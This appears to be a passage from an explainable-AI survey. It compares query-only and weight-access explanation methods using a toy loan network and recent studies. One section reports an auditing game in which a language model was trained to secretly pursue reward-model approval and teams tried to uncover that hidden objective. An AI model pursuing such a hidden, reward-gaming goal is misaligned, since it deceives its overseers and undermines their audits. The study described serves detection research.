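Even a complete record of a network's steps would not explain why it learned them. Camburu recounts a well-known case in which neural networks predicted the risk of death from pneumonia much better than traditional methods. In the training data, patients with a history of asthma died less often than others because their higher risk led hospitals to treat them faster and more attentively. A model that learns this pattern will predict that asthma lowers the risk of death. Querying the model can reveal this, and examining its weights can reveal how it computes the prediction. But only someone who knows how the hospitals produced the data can explain the pattern or see how dangerous it would be to send such patients home.

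The loan network raises a similar question about h2, which lowers people's scores when their income and debt are both high. Suppose the lender had trained the network on its own records, and the records of such borrowers came mostly from one town where the main employer had closed. A loan officer who wanted to know whether there was any good reason for the deduction could find the answer in that history, but not in the weights, which contain no information about the closure.

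Knowing a network's design can also explain odd attribution scores. Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients on a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a given target, and noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical scores even though their neighbours differed. This happened because the architecture did not fully combine the information about atoms and pairs of atoms, so all atoms of the same type with the same numbers of each kind of bond contributed identically.

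Training data also help with the choices that query-based methods leave open. The Shapley calculation for the refused applicant included someone with a debt of 0.5 and no income, whom the lender may never have met. If the records show that a typical approved customer has income 0.6 and debt 0.3, the lender can use that customer as the baseline. All four combinations then describe ordinary people, and the values are 0.25 for income and −0.55 for debt, which together account for the gap between this applicant's 0.3 and the typical customer's 0.6. The records also supply the typical differences in income and debt that Wachter and colleagues use to scale a counterfactual.

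Integrated gradients also need a baseline, and both the network's internals and the data matter in choosing it. Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. For text, they use a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word inside the network. No text corresponds to that vector, so nobody could submit it as a query. They justify this choice by noting that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

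None of the benefits of knowing the training data requires access to the weights. A lender, for example, could publish a summary of its records while keeping the network secret. Open-weight developers mostly release the weights and keep the training data secret.

### Different answers for one open network

With the weights, inputs and baseline all known, the methods still give the refused applicant different scores:

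| Method | Income | Debt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1 | −3 |
| LRP, with a share for the bias | 0.8 | −1.5 |
| LRP, without the bias | 1.415 | −1.115 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1.415 | −1.115 |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 0.95 | −0.65 |

The gradient measures something different from the other methods, so its figures needn't match theirs. The difference between integrated gradients and Shapley values is harder to explain, because both divide the same 0.3 between the same two inputs from the same baseline. Most of that difference comes from h1. The Shapley calculation includes an applicant with debt and no income, for whom h1 is off and the debt doesn't lower the output. Integrated gradients follow a straight line along which income always exceeds debt, so adding debt lowers the output at every point.

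Each method is provably the only one that meets a certain set of conditions. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet theirs. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients are the only method that follows a single path from baseline to input and always treats interchangeable inputs alike. They add that other methods also qualify if averaging over several paths is allowed, and Shapley values are such an average. In their example, the output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients credit the first input with the entire change, whereas Shapley values credit each input with half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective". Examining the weights more closely wouldn't settle the choice, since nobody disagrees about what the function is.

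### Scores that cannot predict what happens next

People often read an attribution as a prediction. If income has a positive score, surely more income would help. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a large class of methods this inference can be worthless, and the class includes both SHAP, which needs only queries, and integrated gradients. The methods in question have two properties:

- They are *complete*, meaning that the scores sum to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline.
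- They are *linear*, meaning that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score that its own function would give it.

The user wants to know how the output responds when one input moves within a distance δ of its present value, and has two hypotheses, for example that the score rises with income or that it falls. The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline gives some weight to values more than δ away. It also assumes that, for whatever behaviour the user has in mind inside the range, the class of possible models contains those that behave that way there and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, because networks built from max(0, ·) can reproduce any function made of linear pieces.

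Under these assumptions, any rule for choosing between the hypotheses from the attribution alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the chance of a correct verdict when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the chance of a correct verdict when the second is true. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so it does as well as any such rule.

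The proof constructs models that behave in opposite ways near the input but get the same attribution. For example, suppose one lender's score is 0.6 times income, while another's equals income up to 0.4 and then falls as fast as it rose. Both scores are 0 for no income and 0.3 for an income of 0.5, so any complete method with a baseline of zero must give income an attribution of 0.3 in both models. But a small increase in income from 0.5 raises the first lender's score and lowers the second's.

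Attributions for the loan network can mislead in this way. For someone with income 0.6 and debt 0.7, the Shapley value of income is +0.45 relative to a baseline of zero, although a little more income would lower their score. Integrated gradients with the same baseline give −0.14, which has the right sign. With the strong applicant as the baseline, however, they attribute a loss of 0.21 to this person's lower income, which suggests that earning more would help.

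A score of zero can also mislead. With the baseline in the middle of both scales, the refused applicant's debt had a Shapley value of 0, even though the slope there was −3. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations* holds that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. The theorem doesn't contradict this, since +0.45 has a meaning as a share of a total. But an applicant wants to know the effect of a change, which a share of a total doesn't determine.

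This result concerns worst cases, and attributions might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tabular data (one of them about credit approval) and three of images. They tested whether attributions could be used to infer which way to move an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and the gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

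The methods that did better on tabular data describe the function close to the input, while those that did badly compare the input with a baseline. Each group includes one method that works from queries and one that uses gradients from inside the network, so for these questions the type of explanation mattered more than access to the network's internals. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient reliably separates sensitive from insensitive inputs if the changes to them are small enough.

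For larger changes, their remedy is to query the model repeatedly and look at the answers. If the output can't change more than L times as fast as the input, n random queries within the range δ never raise a false alarm, and they detect an effect of size ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a probability of 92%. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially when several inputs can change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate it at roughly 20,000 for ten inputs. An auditor with only query access could do this by making enough queries, while someone who had the weights and relied on integrated gradients would have no guarantee.

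*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that linear attributions fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues assume that models can be complicated. It proposes scoring groups of features together. For the refused applicant, that might mean reporting the deduction of 0.3 as the joint effect of income and debt instead of splitting it between them.

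### Networks too large to read

The experiments in this section are easy to interpret because the loan network has only two hidden units. But for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. Even the successful diagrams cover a small part of what the model does. They don't explain why the model draws more on some earlier words than on others. According to Anthropic, in 2025 a person needed a few hours to understand one diagram for a prompt of only tens of words.

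Researchers with full access to a model's internals also describe the same skill differently. For addition, Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes for the sum's size and last digit, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices that turn like clock hands. Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models add using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. These descriptions may well be compatible, but nobody could have read any of them directly from the weights.

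The diagrams are also surrogates, like LIME's linear models, but they imitate a network's steps as well as its outputs, so they can be wrong in more places. Lindsey and colleagues warn that some of the indirect effects in a diagram may not exist in the original model, and that even an accurate diagram simplifies the model heavily. They think their tools can sometimes catch a dangerous line of reasoning that the outputs don't reveal. But they would count finding nothing as only very modest evidence that a model was safe, because there would be a significant chance that the tools had missed a problem.

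## Experiments that compare explanation with and without internal access

If an explanation says the lender's network refused an applicant because of their postcode, either the explanation method made a mistake or the network does use postcodes. Someone who doesn't know how the network works can't tell which. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) gives this ambiguity as one reason not to judge explanations by how sensible they look.

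Researchers have proposed many automatic scores for explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use such scores, and sorted the scores into 41 groups. But some of the scores are unreliable. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) deliberately damaged explanations by adding noise or shuffling which input value goes with which effect, then checked whether each score rated the intact version better. A score called faithfulness correlation did so 98% of the time. Complexity and sparseness, two scores that reward explanations for concentrating on a few inputs, did so only about a third of the time.

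### Explaining a model whose rule is known

A more direct test is to explain a model whose rule the tester already knows, and compare the explanation with the rule. In this white-box check, the explanation method itself may still use only queries. For example, the loan network does not use postcodes, so a method that attributes a refusal to a postcode is wrong.

A tester who knows the rule still has to decide what counts as a correct explanation of it. Under the rule "A or B", when both are true, changing either one alone doesn't change the result, so by one common standard neither matters. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) rejects that standard and uses the degree of responsibility. A variable's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change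 before changing that variable affects the result. A and B each have a responsibility of 1/2 when both are true and 1 when both are false.

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues then tested explanation tools on models that predict the values of random logical formulas. In the harder formulas, turning a variable on can make the result true in some cases and false in others. For those with three variables, Shapley values, which need only queries, identified the right top variables in 40% of cases, against 23% for the gradient. With ten variables, the gradient did better, at 24% against 15%. KernelSHAP, which approximates the same Shapley values, never got above 4%. B-ReX, which also needs only queries, did best throughout, with 75% for three variables and 38% for ten. But they designed B-ReX to approximate responsibility, the quantity they were scoring, so it had an advantage over tools designed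 to measure something else.

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 networks by hand so that each detects one chemical pattern in a molecule. The networks made no mistakes on millions of real molecules, so the right explanation is less open to dispute. A perfect explanation ranks every atom in the pattern above every atom outside it, for every test molecule that contains the pattern. Integrated gradients, which need internal access, met this standard for 11 of the 14 networks, compared with two for Shapley sampling, which doesn't need it.

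This apparent advantage of internal access depended on the last step of the network. Matuszek and colleagues built each network in two versions that make the same yes-or-no decisions but calculate the final number differently. In the other version, integrated gradients were perfect for only one network, while Shapley sampling was still perfect for two. They also built a network that detects its pattern reliably but makes integrated gradients spread the credit all over the molecule. None of these networks were trained, and they don't claim that such failures are common in other networks, so the experiment shows that internal access can fail to help, but not how often this happens.

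### Planted rules in language models

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) applies the white-box check to language models and, unlike the other tests, controls a model's statements about itself. The researchers fine-tuned (trained further) 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model, each to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about the case. Each copy had to follow its own randomly drawn decision tree, which used one to four of the facts. The researchers kept only copies that answered more than 95% of new cases correctly.

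A third of the copies learned to give their true reasons along with the answer. Another third learned to give reasons from a different tree that shared no facts with the real one, so a copy that decided by a car's price might cite its colour. The rest had no training in giving reasons.

The test was whether someone could work out a copy's rule from ten randomly chosen cases and its answers to them. GPT-5.1 looked at these and wrote down a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other cases. Some versions of GPT-5.1's task also included the output of one internal tool, or the reasons that the copy gave when prompted with "yes, because" or "no, because". This is the percentage of the 90 cases that came out right, on average:

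| Added to the ten answers | Copies without reasons | Copies with true reasons | Copies with false reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's own reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

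Each figure has a margin of error of about two points. Relevance patching passes scores back through the layers using rules like those of LRP. The logit lens translates each layer's activations into words, as if that layer were the last. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that people can often name.

When the copies gave true reasons, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave no reasons or false ones, the two gradient-based methods improved on using the ten answers alone by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. The other internal tools gave no reliable improvement. False reasons did some harm, but GPT-5.1 limited it by checking them against the ten answers.

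The gradient methods were much better at finding the right facts than these percentages suggest. For copies without reasons, Zhong and colleagues compared the facts in GPT-5.1's rule with those in the real tree, using a score that penalises both missing and wrong facts. Relevance patching scored 78.4%, against 61.6% for the answers alone. But a tree that uses four facts contains 15 tests, many with their own numerical thresholds, and knowing which four facts it uses doesn't reveal those thresholds. For these trees, even relevance patching led to only 60.8% correct predictions.

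To see why the other tools did so badly, Zhong and colleagues looked at the scores that each tool gave to five of the facts about cars. With relevance patching, whether the fact was part of the copy's rule accounted for 56% of the variation in scores. With the logit lens, it accounted for 2%, while which fact was being scored accounted for 47%. A sparse autoencoder may show a strong feature for BMWs when the car is a BMW, whether or not the copy uses the brand to decide. That feature correctly describes what the network represents, but the tools were meant to find what the network uses in its decisions.

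Other possible reasons are more mundane. The autoencoder features came from the original Gemma and may not suit the fine-tuned copies well. Zhong and colleagues tried mixing general text into the fine-tuning to keep the copies closer to the original, but it made no clear difference. The circuit-tracing diagrams were so long that they had to be cut to about 200,000 tokens (word fragments), and any reader might struggle with text of that length. Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, try 78 variations over about 25 hours to see whether better use of the tools would help. The best one predicted 82.7% of car-purchase cases correctly, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching. It still relied on gradients, and the attempts with autoencoder features were discarded.

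### How much the internals could add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on the benefit of internal access. Let D be the queries and answers, V the model's own explanation, W the output of an internal tool, X a new case and Y the model's answer to it. The best possible accuracy with W is higher than the best possible accuracy without it by at most

√(I/2), where I = I(Y; W | D, V, X)

Here I is the average amount of information that W adds about the answer when D, V and X are already known. The unit is the nat, and the result of a fair coin toss contains about 0.69 nats.

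The bound follows from Pinsker's inequality. The best predictor picks the more likely answer, so if it assigns probability p to "yes", it is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. If seeing W changes p to q, accuracy rises on average by at most the average of |q − p|. By Pinsker's inequality, changing p to q requires at least 2(q − p)² nats of information, and averaging over all cases gives the bound.

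A gain of five percentage points therefore requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats. Barely more than this can be enough. If both answers are equally likely without W, and W makes one of them 55% likely, accuracy rises by five points and W supplies 0.00501 nats. But a similar amount of information can also leave accuracy unchanged. If "yes" is 75% likely without W, and W raises this to 80% half of the time and lowers it to 70% the other half, the best prediction is always "yes" and accuracy stays at 75%.

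The bound is most useful when I is zero. An applicant who has already worked out all four of the loan network's formulas from queries would not predict other people's scores any better after seeing the weights. For a larger network, the internals can improve predictions only if they provide information that the queries did not.

That is true of a perfect predictor, but GPT-5.1 isn't one. An internal tool might help it just by pointing to a pattern already present in the ten answers, in which case the measured gain would not come from information that only the internals contain. Another result from Zhong and colleagues gives some reason to suspect this. They tried a simple program that, without using the model's internals, generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that agree with all ten answers, and has them vote on each new case. It got 77.1% right for copies without reasons,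 76.3% for those with true reasons and 78.5% for those with false ones. It beat GPT-5.1 with the gradient in two of the three groups and was between 0.2 and 3.1 points behind relevance patching.

The program had an unfair advantage because it assumed that the rule was a decision tree, which GPT-5.1 had not been told. Outsiders rarely know what kind of rule a real model follows. Still, on this test, knowing the kind of rule helped about as much as having the gradient.

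When the investigator had only three answers and the copies gave no reasons or false ones, relevance patching led by about ten points, and its lead shrank as the number of answers grew. All the queries were random. A loan applicant would do better to change one thing at a time, and Zhong and colleagues call letting the investigator choose the queries a natural next step. The gain of 3 to 5 points therefore applies to an investigator who has few queries and cannot choose them. An auditor who can send a million chosen queries might gain less from the internals, at least for rules as simple as these, but might gain more for rules that depend on something no one has thought to vary.

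### A search for a hidden objective

In Pando, the investigator knows which ten facts could matter. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set a more open-ended problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed would earn high ratings from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. Among other things, it had learned that reward models give higher ratings to recipes with chocolate in them. The researchers then asked four teams, who knew nothing about this, to find out what was wrong with the model.

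The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the hidden objective, but the fourth team, which could only query the model, did not.

This is the most realistic of the experiments, and the result is what a defender of transparency would predict. But it is a single game with only one team that lacked the weights. If three of the four teams were going to succeed regardless of access, there was still a one in four chance that this team would be the one to fail. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, and one of the techniques that worked was searching the data, which doesn't require the weights. The game doesn't show how a team with only one of the two would have done.

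Sparse autoencoders also worked, although they did not help in Pando. The two results may be compatible. An unexpected topic in a list of what a network represents could be the first clue for someone who has no idea what to look for, but the list is of little use to someone who already has the ten candidates and wants to know which of them count.

### Describing image classes from probabilities

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on ordinary trained image classifiers with no planted rule. Its method tries to describe in words the features a classifier associates with a class, using only the classifier's output probabilities. A language model writes a short description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier gives the probability that the image belongs to the class. The language model then revises the description using a summary of whether the probability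 is rising or falling. After up to 1,000 rounds, the method returns the five words whose images the classifier rated highest. At 15 seconds a round on two high-end graphics processors, one class can take about four hours.

Carnemolla and colleagues tried this on 30 classes and two classifiers, ResNet50 and the newer design ViT. They compared the words with the class name, captions of the training images, and a separate set of images. Higher scores are better, and random words score 0.03. In each cell, the first figure is for ResNet50 and the second for ViT.

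| Method | What it needs | Class name | Captions | Images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPDissect | Weights and images | 0.77, 0.27 | 0.73, 0.30 | 0.85, 0.36 |
| WWW | Weights and images | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.66, 0.63 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47, 0.34 | 0.49, 0.34 | 0.42, 0.36 |
| UNBOX | Output probabilities | 0.64, 0.49 | 0.63, 0.45 | 0.56, 0.43 |

UNBOX scores higher than DEXTER in every comparison and has the best scores for ViT in two of the three. It scores lower than CLIPDissect on ResNet50, and lower than WWW when the comparison is with images. CLIPDissect and WWW used those images to find their words, so that comparison favours them. The methods also use different vocabularies and helper models, so the differences in score don't come from access alone.

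A bigger problem is that words score well if they fit the class, whether or not the classifier relies on what they describe. Carnemolla and colleagues found that ResNet50 often recognises a snorkel by the water around it. In those cases "water" describes the classifier's behaviour better than "snorkel" does, but it scores lower because it is less similar to the class name. Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that some low scores reflect real biases in the classifier. That may be so, but a low score could also mean that the explanation is wrong, and the score alone can't show which is the case.

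Another of their experiments comes closer to a white-box check. It uses Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds, mostly waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. Classifiers trained on it are known to rely on the background. UNBOX produced the words "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. Carnemolla and colleagues used words like these to sort the training images into groups, then retrained the classifier to do well on every group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.6% to 88.6%, compared with 90.5% using DEXTER's words and 89.9% using the true groups.

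So outside access was enough to find this bias, and it allowed a repair nearly as good as the one DEXTER made possible with the weights. Repairing the classifier still required the training images, which an outside auditor would not have. UNBOX does badly when a class depends on something hard to put into words, like the texture of the foliage around howler monkeys. It also needs probabilities, because with only the label "waterbird" or "landbird", the language model could not tell whether its latest description was closer than the one before.

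### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer judge an explanation by how much of the model someone could reconstruct from it. For each input, they use the explanation to draw a curve of how the output changes with that input. To predict the output for a new case, they read each input's effect off its curve and add the effects up. They fit only the overall level, so a good prediction has to come from the explanation.

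The loan network shows what this involves. Suppose that incomes and debts are independent and evenly spread from 0 to 1. The average score of everyone with income x1 is x1²/2, and the average score of everyone with debt x2 is (1 − x2)² − x2²/2. (These are the network's partial dependence curves, which an outsider can estimate with queries.) Adding them up and subtracting the overall average, 1/6, so as not to count it twice, gives

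x1²/2 + (1 − x2)² − x2²/2 − 1/6

For the refused applicant at (0.8, 0.5), the formula gives 0.28, very close to the true score of 0.3. Across all applicants, it accounts for 69% of the variation in scores. But it gives someone with no income and no debt a score of 0.83, enough for a loan, where the network gives 0, because it adds the same amount for low debt at every income and the network doesn't.

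Selbæk and Hammer applied the method to 13 real data sets and four kinds of model, only one of which was a neural network. The first column of figures below gives each predictor's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case, such as a spam email or a diabetic patient, above a random negative one. The AUC is averaged over the four kinds of model and the eight data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. The second column shows how much of the variation in the model's own outputs the rebuilt predictor accounts for, over all 13 data sets.

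| Predictor | AUC | Share of the model's variation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The black-box models | 0.917 | |
| Interpretable model, fitted to the data | 0.900 | |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 80% |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 | 70% |
| Linear model, fitted to the data | 0.883 | |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.870 | 71% |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 54% |

The interpretable model is a sum of one curve per input, fitted directly to the outcomes. Selbæk and Hammer conclude from these figures that an accurate black box with explanations performs well, because it is more accurate than the interpretable model and its explanations convey nearly as much.

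The AUC column is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful. The linear model had no contact with the black box and still reached 0.883, so a predictor can do well at these tasks without any information about the model it supposedly explains. The second column is a better guide, and even SHAP misses a fifth of the variation there. SHAP also had some internal access, because Selbæk and Hammer used TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of the trees, for the two kinds of model made of decision trees. Partial dependence needs only queries and reached 0.890.

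Their most useful result for the question of access is a proof that, if the inputs are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves matches the model as closely as any sum of separate effects can. For the loan network, the closest possible match is 69%. Someone with all the weights who described the network by one curve for income and one for debt could do no better than an outsider with enough queries. To account for the other 31%, either would have to describe how income and debt interact.

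## Whether an explanation without transparency is good enough

One curve for income and one for debt can account for at most 69% of the variation in the loan network's scores, so someone given such a summary may doubt that it explains the network. Rudin argues that every simplified copy of a model has this problem. If an explanation matched the network on all inputs, it would compute the same function, and the lender could use it instead of the network. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong on some inputs. If a copy agrees with a model 90% of the time, someone who doesn't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong can't rely on it in any one case.

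For high-stakes decisions such as bail, Rudin would therefore use inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough to follow directly, instead of trying to explain black boxes. She denies that this usually makes predictions much less accurate. Selbæk and Hammer's results on tabular data support her, since their interpretable model was almost as accurate as the black boxes. A lender with two numbers per applicant can therefore hardly justify using a model that nobody can follow. Her case is weaker for images and translation, where many developers see a considerable advantage in neural networks.

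Her argument against explanations applies to copies of a model, such as LIME's linear formulas and TREPAN's trees, but not to the statement that a debt of about 0.433 would have got the refused applicant a loan. That statement is true of the network, but it couldn't replace the network because it concerns only one applicant.

### Explanations as idealised models

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends the copies as well. Critics call them rationalisations, and Fleisher reconstructs their argument like this:

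1. The explanation computes a different function from the black box.
2. It represents the black box imperfectly.
3. An explanation with both shortcomings probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So such explanations don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because it would also count against much of science. The ideal gas law treats molecules as taking up almost no space and never attracting each other. Both assumptions are false, but a student who learns the law understands gases better. Biologists use a model to explain why vampire bats share food, and it assumes that the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually. These assumptions are even further from the truth, and they help by leaving out everything except the long-run benefit of sharing. Philosophers call such deliberate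 falsehoods idealisations.

On Fleisher's account, people understand why something happened if they grasp some of the causal patterns behind it and can use that information. LIME helps them do this much as the gas law does. It replaces a complicated function with one that a person can work out on paper. It sets unimportant features to zero, showing that they make no real difference. It also concentrates on small changes, which are the ones an applicant is most likely to be able to make. Fleisher grants that a mistake can also make a model simple, so a simplification must also predict well.

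The gas law is useful partly because physicists know where it is inaccurate. LIME's formula for the refused applicant, 1 + x1 − 3·x2, is exact as long as income exceeds debt and the two sum to more than 1, but the applicant can't tell this from the formula. Someone with income 0.3 and debt 0.2 who used it would calculate a score of 0.7 and expect a loan, but the network would give them a score of 0.2.

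Someone with access to the weights can read these limits directly, while someone who can only query the network finds them only along the lines they test. This is a serious drawback when the form has hundreds of inputs. Still, physicists also had to find the limits of the gas law by experiment, and experiments are much easier to run on a network than on the climate or the economy.

The comparison between LIME and the gas law works less well for the factors they leave out. The gas law treats the attraction between molecules as zero, which doesn't mislead physicists because they already know that molecules attract each other. But an applicant who sees no score for postcode can't tell whether the network ignores postcodes or LIME left them out to keep the explanation short.

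Fleisher's reply therefore shows that a partly false explanation can help someone understand a network, but not that the explanations people actually receive do help, as Fleisher acknowledges. Different methods often disagree about the same decision, some are vulnerable to deliberate attacks, and successful uses may be relatively rare now.

### Two kinds of opacity

How much an explanation can help also depends on why the network is hard to understand. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does, and training-opaque if they can't say how the training data led to its weights.

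To find the causes of opacity, Søgaard takes models that people consider transparent, such as small decision trees, and adds one property of neural networks at a time. Nonlinearity doesn't make them opaque, since small trees are already nonlinear and people follow them easily. Neither does using continuous numbers or having internal variables with no obvious meaning. But no one can follow a tree with a million nested conditions, so size alone is enough for inference-opacity. Networks are training-opaque because they learn from small batches of data in a random order, which affects the final weights. This can make even a network with two weights training-opaque.

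If size is the problem, the remedy is a smaller model that behaves similarly. Søgaard describes the search for one as minimising

Σ ℓ(yᵢᵃ, yᵢᵒ) + λ · ‖θᵃ‖₀

Here yᵢᵒ is the original network's output for case i, yᵢᵃ is the smaller model's output, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. ‖θᵃ‖₀ is the number of non-zero weights in the smaller model, and λ sets how much its size matters. Søgaard compares shrinking the model to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where a half-page summary has to leave out more than a full-page one. Modest reductions don't help much. Researchers can sometimes remove 95% of the weights with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000.

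The formula uses only the original network's outputs, so someone with only query access can use it to reduce inference-opacity. Neither querying the finished network nor having its weights is enough to reduce training-opacity, because the weights don't record the order in which the data arrived. Søgaard thinks reducing it would take the complete training history.

### Whether scientists can trust an opaque network

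Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, gives a reason for wanting more than a good summary. Scientists constantly depend on work they can't check, because nobody in a large collaboration has all the necessary expertise. Koskinen follows a widely held view that this is acceptable only because they trust colleagues who can take responsibility for what they do. This trust is more than reliance, since a colleague who invents data betrays the others, while a faulty thermometer only disappoints them. Scientists may use instruments they don't understand as long as someone trustworthy understands them and answers for them. Nobody can do this for an opaque network, since even its developers can't fully grasp how it reaches its results.

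Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan can point to the plaques, describe her training and cite her record of accurate diagnoses. Neither she nor anyone else can be sure that nothing else influenced her. If that is enough for her colleagues, Peters argues, comparable evidence about a network should be enough too, and a demand for full transparency would make every scientist untrustworthy. (Søgaard makes a similar point with a doctor who happens to have seen sleep apnoea only in patients with bushy eyebrows, and who may now be diagnosing eyebrows without knowing it. A network's calculations could at least be printed out.)

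Koskinen, as Peters quotes her, objects that explanation methods don't let researchers check whether a network's classifications are morally and socially acceptable. Peters answers that LIME or SHAP can show whether gender or race affected an output. Developers can test these explanations, for instance by hiding the features a method highlights and seeing whether the network's performance drops. No single test is foolproof, but he thinks several together can justify confidence.

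The comparison with human minds weakens Koskinen's argument less than Peters suggests, because she already accepts that researchers' thinking isn't fully transparent even to themselves. In her view, scientists deal with this through documentation, peer review and taking responsibility for their work. She and Peters therefore disagree about whether developers can take responsibility for an opaque network in the same way. Peters makes a good case that they can. Developers choose the training data, test the network and retrain it if something is wrong, and it would be odd if they could escape responsibility because their own product is opaque. He also thinks that trust is a matter of degree and that how faithful a study's explanations must be depends partly on its stakes.

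But the developers in this argument have the weights and the training data, though they don't fully understand the network. Peters therefore shows, at most, that trust doesn't require full understanding. A scientist who queries a company's closed model is in a weaker position and has to trust that the company has done the tests, unless it publishes them.

### When explanations agree

Several of the tests that Peters recommends look for agreement between explanations. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, turn this idea into formal criteria. Different methods with the same goal should give the same explanation of the same output, and different explanations of different outputs. Before anyone compares methods, though, each one has to be consistent by itself. Let zᵢ and zⱼ be two cases, each made up of an input and its output, and let X(zᵢ) and X(zⱼ) be a method's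 explanations of them. Then:

- if d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) < ε, then d(X(zᵢ), X(zⱼ)) < δ
- if d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) > ε′, then d(X(zᵢ), X(zⱼ)) > δ′

Here d′ is the distance between the cases, and d is the distance between the explanations. The other symbols are tolerances, which depend on the context. In words, similar cases should get similar explanations, and different cases should get different ones.

Without the requirement about different cases, a method that highlighted the same features every time would pass. This is a real danger. Schuster and Boge cite an experiment in which most kinds of saliency map looked very similar for a trained network and an untrained one with random weights. They also cite Rudin's example of nearly identical saliency maps that "explain" two completely different predictions.

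They propose these criteria because there is usually no known true explanation to compare a method's output with. They treat consistency as necessary for trust but not sufficient, since consistent explanations can all be wrong. Their paper is conceptual, and they leave it to future experiments to measure how often explanations that meet the criteria are correct.

In the loan network, where the truth is known, a correct explanation can be inconsistent. For someone with income 0.55 and debt 0.44, the exact gradient is (2, −2). If the debt rises slightly to 0.46, the score drops only from 0.22 to 0.17, but the gradient jumps to (1, −3) because h2 has switched on. Conversely, the refused applicant and the strong applicant with a score of 1.0 have the same gradient, although the lender treats them quite differently. A weaker version of Schuster and Boge's criterion allows for such pairs, since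 it requires only that very different cases rarely get similar explanations. An inconsistent explanation is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it may reflect an abrupt change in the network rather than a fault in the method.

Schuster and Boge mention studies in which LIME and SHAP rarely agreed, and treat this as a failure of robustness. But by their own rule, only methods with the same goal should have to agree, and LIME and SHAP measure different things.

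### What each purpose requires

Schuster and Boge think the right level of detail depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model needs a more faithful explanation than someone deciding whether to believe one prediction. How much access to the model they need also depends on the purpose.

Queries are enough if the refused applicant wants the decision reversed, because they show how far the debt has to fall. The weights would give the same figure with less work. An applicant who wants to contest the decision needs to know what the lender held against them. Fleisher points out that a lender who blames low income for a refusal that had another cause hasn't given the applicant the real reason, even if the applicant finds it convincing. An applicant who can resubmit the form with a higher income may be able to expose this. But neither queries nor the weights can establish that the lender entered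 the right debt or used the same network on the day of the decision. For that, the applicant needs the lender's records.

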